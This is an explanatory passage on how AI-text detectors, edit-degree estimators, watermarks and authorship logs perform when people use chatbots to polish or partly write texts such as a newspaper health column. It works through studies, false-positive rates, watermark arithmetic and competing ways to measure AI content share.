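In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) built a detector simple enough to follow by hand. It measures 14 features of a text, such as sentence length, punctuation, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and entropy (how evenly the text spreads its use of words). It multiplies each feature by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold, and any text that scores above it counts as AI-generated.

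A smaller version could use only two features, lexical diversity and entropy, each measured in standard deviations from the average human text. Its total is 1.5 times the diversity plus the entropy, minus 2. An average human text totals −2, which converts to a score of 0.12. The AI-generated texts that Shan and colleagues collected were about two standard deviations higher on diversity and one higher on entropy, for a total of 2 and a score of 0.88. Any threshold near 0.5 would separate these two scores.

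Suppose a chatbot tightens the journalist's draft of the health column. Shan and colleagues found that AI editing raised diversity slightly and lowered entropy. If each moved by 0.3, the total would be −1.85 and the score 0.14, almost the same as for the average human text. The weights and the 0.3 shifts are invented, but the real detector was also far less effective at telling AI-edited text from human text. It distinguished AI-generated text from human text with over 90% accuracy in most tests.

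Neural network detectors learn their own features and are better at identifying AI-edited text. They can also flag too much, as their results on lightly polished writing show.

### Lightly polished writing

In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Saha and Feizi, who don't sell detectors, had five language models polish 300 texts from before chatbots were common. Each text was polished to different degrees, and they ran the resulting 14,700 or so versions through 12 detectors. They set each detector's threshold to separate untouched human text from fully AI-generated text as accurately as possible. At those thresholds, most detectors flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched human texts.

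Light AI polishing sharply raised the share of texts that detectors flagged. A detector called GLTR flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of those that GPT-4o had polished to an "extremely minor" degree. When Llama 2, an older and smaller model, did the same polishing, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the results, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

The Llama 2 results probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers discarded any version whose meaning had drifted too far from the original. In one part of the experiment, they kept 1,152 of a possible 1,200 versions from GPT-4o but only 744 from Llama 2. Llama 2 evidently changed more than it was told to, so some of its "extremely minor" edits may have been fairly large. The commercial companies have also updated their detectors since then.

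Many detectors flagged lightly and heavily polished texts at nearly the same rate, which is a more serious problem for regulators. One flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 10.1% of texts when AI was told to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when AI was told to change 75%. A flag from either tool therefore does little to help regulators decide whether AI substantially altered a text.

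The problem also occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested chatbots as detectors. GPT-4o recognised 99.2% of untouched human articles as human-written, but only 87% of articles in which Llama 3 had polished a quarter of the text.

Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule. The EU's marking rule exempts minor corrections, so a flag would be a false alarm if the Polish doctor had a chatbot correct the grammar in her leaflet. The same flag would be correct if she sent a paper to a journal that asks authors to declare even language help, so no single threshold could suit both rules.

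### Estimating the degree of editing

Newer tools try to measure how much AI changed. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. In the first, each passage was written by either a person or AI, as when a chatbot writes the summary above a journalist's own paragraphs. In the second, the contributions are entangled, as when a chatbot rewrites one of the journalist's paragraphs but keeps her ideas. A detector can look for the boundary between human and AI passages only in the first kind, because entangled text has no such boundary.

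The researchers had language models edit human texts according to 303 instructions and measured the distance between each original and its edited version. One measure compared numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. The other counted how many phrases in the edited version had a close match in the original. They then trained a model, EditLens, to predict that distance from the edited version alone.

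EditLens sorted about 90% of test texts correctly into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for Pangram's commercial detector. It also scored 0.90 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms across the three classes. That score fell to 0.87 on emails, which it had not been trained on, and to 0.85 on text from an unfamiliar language model. Three of the four researchers work at Pangram Labs, though its commercial detector was among those that did worse.

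They also tested it on 1,768 texts edited with Grammarly, a writing assistant. The instruction "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" the highest. That matches the European Commission's examples, in which corrections are exempt and summaries must be marked. But the researchers had to choose their own cut-off for edits too small to count. After looking at examples, they decided to treat a text as human if its distance from the original was below 0.03.

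*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) scores individual words. It defines the overall amount of AI editing as the proportion of words affected (scope) multiplied by how far those words depart from the original (intensity). If AI lightly adjusts 90% of the words in a column at an average intensity of 0.2, the total is 0.18, the same as if it thoroughly rewrites 20% of them at an intensity of 0.9. A regulator concerned with meaning would probably treat the two columns differently.

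MixDetect scores a randomly chosen edited word higher than a randomly chosen unedited word about 88% of the time. When people revised their own essays by hand, the average score stayed at 0.011, while AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594. The researchers warn against using MixDetect as the only basis for judging someone's authorship or misconduct.

Both tools measure how much a text reads as if AI had worked on it, not who wrote the first draft. When experts edited AI-generated text by hand, EditLens scores fell in 89% of cases. If an author had a chatbot draft her Kindle book and then reworked it thoroughly, its score would probably fall too, but Amazon would still class the book as AI-generated. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a detector that tries to identify a text's creator and its editor separately, which is closer to what Amazon asks.

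### What mixing does to a watermark

A watermark is stronger evidence than style, because a person writing unaided would match it only by chance. But mixing in human text weakens the signal. In the earlier example, the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 60%, which gives a fully marked text of *n* tokens a signal of √*n*/5 standard deviations. If only a fraction *p* of the tokens still carries the watermark, the signal falls to *p*√*n*/5.

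The health column has about 900 words, or 1,200 tokens. If the summary is 60 words and the two rewritten paragraphs total 200, then 29% of the column came from the chatbot.

| Share still watermarked | Favoured tokens expected | Standard deviations above chance | Odds that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 720 | 6.9 | 1 in 470 billion |
| 50% | 660 | 3.5 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 29% (the health column) | 635 | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
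| 10% | 612 | 0.7 | 1 in 4 |

If an authority accused a newspaper whenever one of its columns scored this high, about one in 44 unmarked columns would lead to a false accusation. Lowering that rate to 1 in 1,000 would require a higher threshold, and about 45% of the column would have to carry the watermark for the average score to reach it.

A watermark's signal grows slowly with the length of the text, so if the watermarked share is halved, a detector needs four times as much text to get the same signal. A fully watermarked text of 200 tokens, the shortest that the EU code requires signatories to watermark, gives a signal of 2.8 standard deviations. A text with only a tenth of its tokens watermarked would need 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, to give the same signal.

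Testing passages separately can recover some of the signal. If the two rewritten paragraphs were adjacent, they would score 3.3 by themselves. But the authority wouldn't know which passage to test, and the more it tried, the more likely it is that one would score that high by chance.

Editing removes a larger share of the watermark signal than the share of words changed. The favoured group at each step depends on the preceding tokens, so changing one token also disrupts the signals at the tokens that follow. If the scheme uses the previous four tokens, an editor who changes every tenth token destroys half the signals while leaving 90% of the chatbot's tokens in place. A paraphrasing tool that adds no watermark of its own can remove nearly all of the signal without changing the argument.

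A watermark of this kind can't reveal the AI share even in a very long text. Suppose 55% of the tokens are in the favoured group. A chatbot may have written half the text, with a watermark that raised the proportion of favoured tokens from 50% to 60% in that half. Or it may have written all of the text, in predictable prose that left it few choices, so that the watermark raised the proportion only to 55%. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, prove that the count of favoured tokens can't distinguish these two cases.

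They also show that other watermarks do allow an estimate, including one that OpenAI has implemented internally. They suggest that institutions could then cap AI content at 10% in legal briefs and perhaps 50% in homework. But their method estimates the share of watermark signals that survive editing, which can be much smaller than the share of words the AI chose. It works best when edits are spread evenly through the text. Whoever runs the test also needs the provider's secret key, and text from any other company's model counts as human.

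### Three percentages for one column

Even with complete information, "the percentage of AI" has no single value. Suppose the journalist's draft was 940 words long. In 640 of those words, the chatbot only corrected mistakes, replacing 16 words. It shortened her two longest paragraphs from 300 words to 200, keeping 50 of her words, replacing 150 and cutting 100. It then added the 60-word summary.

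Counting words, the chatbot chose 16 + 150 + 60 = 226 of the 900 printed words, or 25%.

Counting edits gives a higher figure. Shan and colleagues count the words someone would have to replace, insert or delete to turn the draft into the final text, then divide by the length of the longer version. Here that is 226 plus the 100 deleted words, or 326 out of 940 (35%).

If the column makes 20 separate points and the chatbot contributed one, a tip about opening windows at night, the chatbot's share of the ideas is 5%.

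Under a 30% limit on AI content, the column would fail if the regulator counted edits and pass if it counted words or ideas. Each count also depends on choices that could change the result. The 50 surviving words in the rewritten paragraphs may be mostly words like "the" and "sleep". If the regulator credited those paragraphs entirely to the chatbot, the AI's share of the words would rise to 31% and the column would fail. Someone else might find ten points in the column instead of 20, which would double the AI's share of the ideas.

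The three measures differ more in other cases. In the table's third column, a chatbot suggests 12 of the 20 points in a journalist's article, and she then types every word herself.

| What the regulator counts | The health column | An AI translation of her own column | A column typed from a chatbot's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the AI chose | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Edits the AI made | 35% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
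| Ideas the AI supplied | 5% | 0% | 60% |

American copyright law comes closest to measuring AI's share of a text by counting words, since it protects expression and not ideas. The EU's exemption for translation makes more sense if the measure is based on ideas.

An outsider could check the first two measures only by comparing the draft with the printed column. To check the third, he would have to know what the journalist had thought of before she opened the chatbot.

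Better detectors wouldn't solve this problem. Amazon's rule can classify two identical passages differently, depending on whether the author or the chatbot wrote the first version. A tool that examines only the final text must give both the same score, so it will misclassify at least one of them.

### Recording how the text was written

A record of the writing process can show who wrote the first version. A word processor's version history saves earlier versions of a document, and a more detailed authorship log can show which words a writer typed, which she pasted and which AI suggestions she accepted. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use as they write, so that newspapers can publish more informative disclosures. With a full log of the health column, the newspaper could calculate the 25% and the 35% exactly.

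A log would not support the 5%, because it covers only what happens inside one program. The journalist could read a chatbot's column on her phone and type it out as her own, which would take about 23 minutes for 900 words at 40 words a minute. Steady typing with few deletions would look suspicious, but typing up her own handwritten column would leave much the same log. Someone determined to cheat could also pause, delete and retype.

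The way a person edits isn't a reliable clue either. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analysed edit logs from people revising scientific abstracts, some written by AI and some by humans. How much each abstract improved depended mostly on how weak it was initially, and hardly at all on whether AI or a human wrote it. An edit log is therefore useful evidence of where text came from only if it records the text entering the document.

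Logs are most useful to writers who want to defend themselves. If a Chinese platform marked the journalist's own post as "suspected" AI, a log of two hours of false starts and rewritten sentences would be better evidence than her word, and far better than a second detector's score. Chinese courts have relied on similar records in copyright cases over images. Reuters Institute's *A human wrote this* describes how several organisations have tried to provide evidence of whether AI generated something, using methods from metadata to detectors, and warns that this isn't easy.

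The log would also contain everything the journalist decided not to publish, such as an accusation she couldn't confirm or the name of a confidential source. It would record when she worked, how fast she typed and where she got stuck. An employer could use that to rank its staff, and a pattern of errors might reveal dyslexia or an illness. Storing the log is cheap, so a newspaper might keep it for years without deciding to.

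Software could reduce the risk by saving only totals, for example that the writer typed 674 words and accepted 226 from AI. Outsiders would then have to trust the count, and the newspaper would have lost the detail that could prove it right. Alternatively, the writer could keep the full log herself and show it only in a dispute. That protects her better, but only if nobody treats a refusal to show it as an admission. If most of her colleagues hand over their logs when a reader complains, a journalist who refuses because hers names a source will look as if she is hiding her use of AI.
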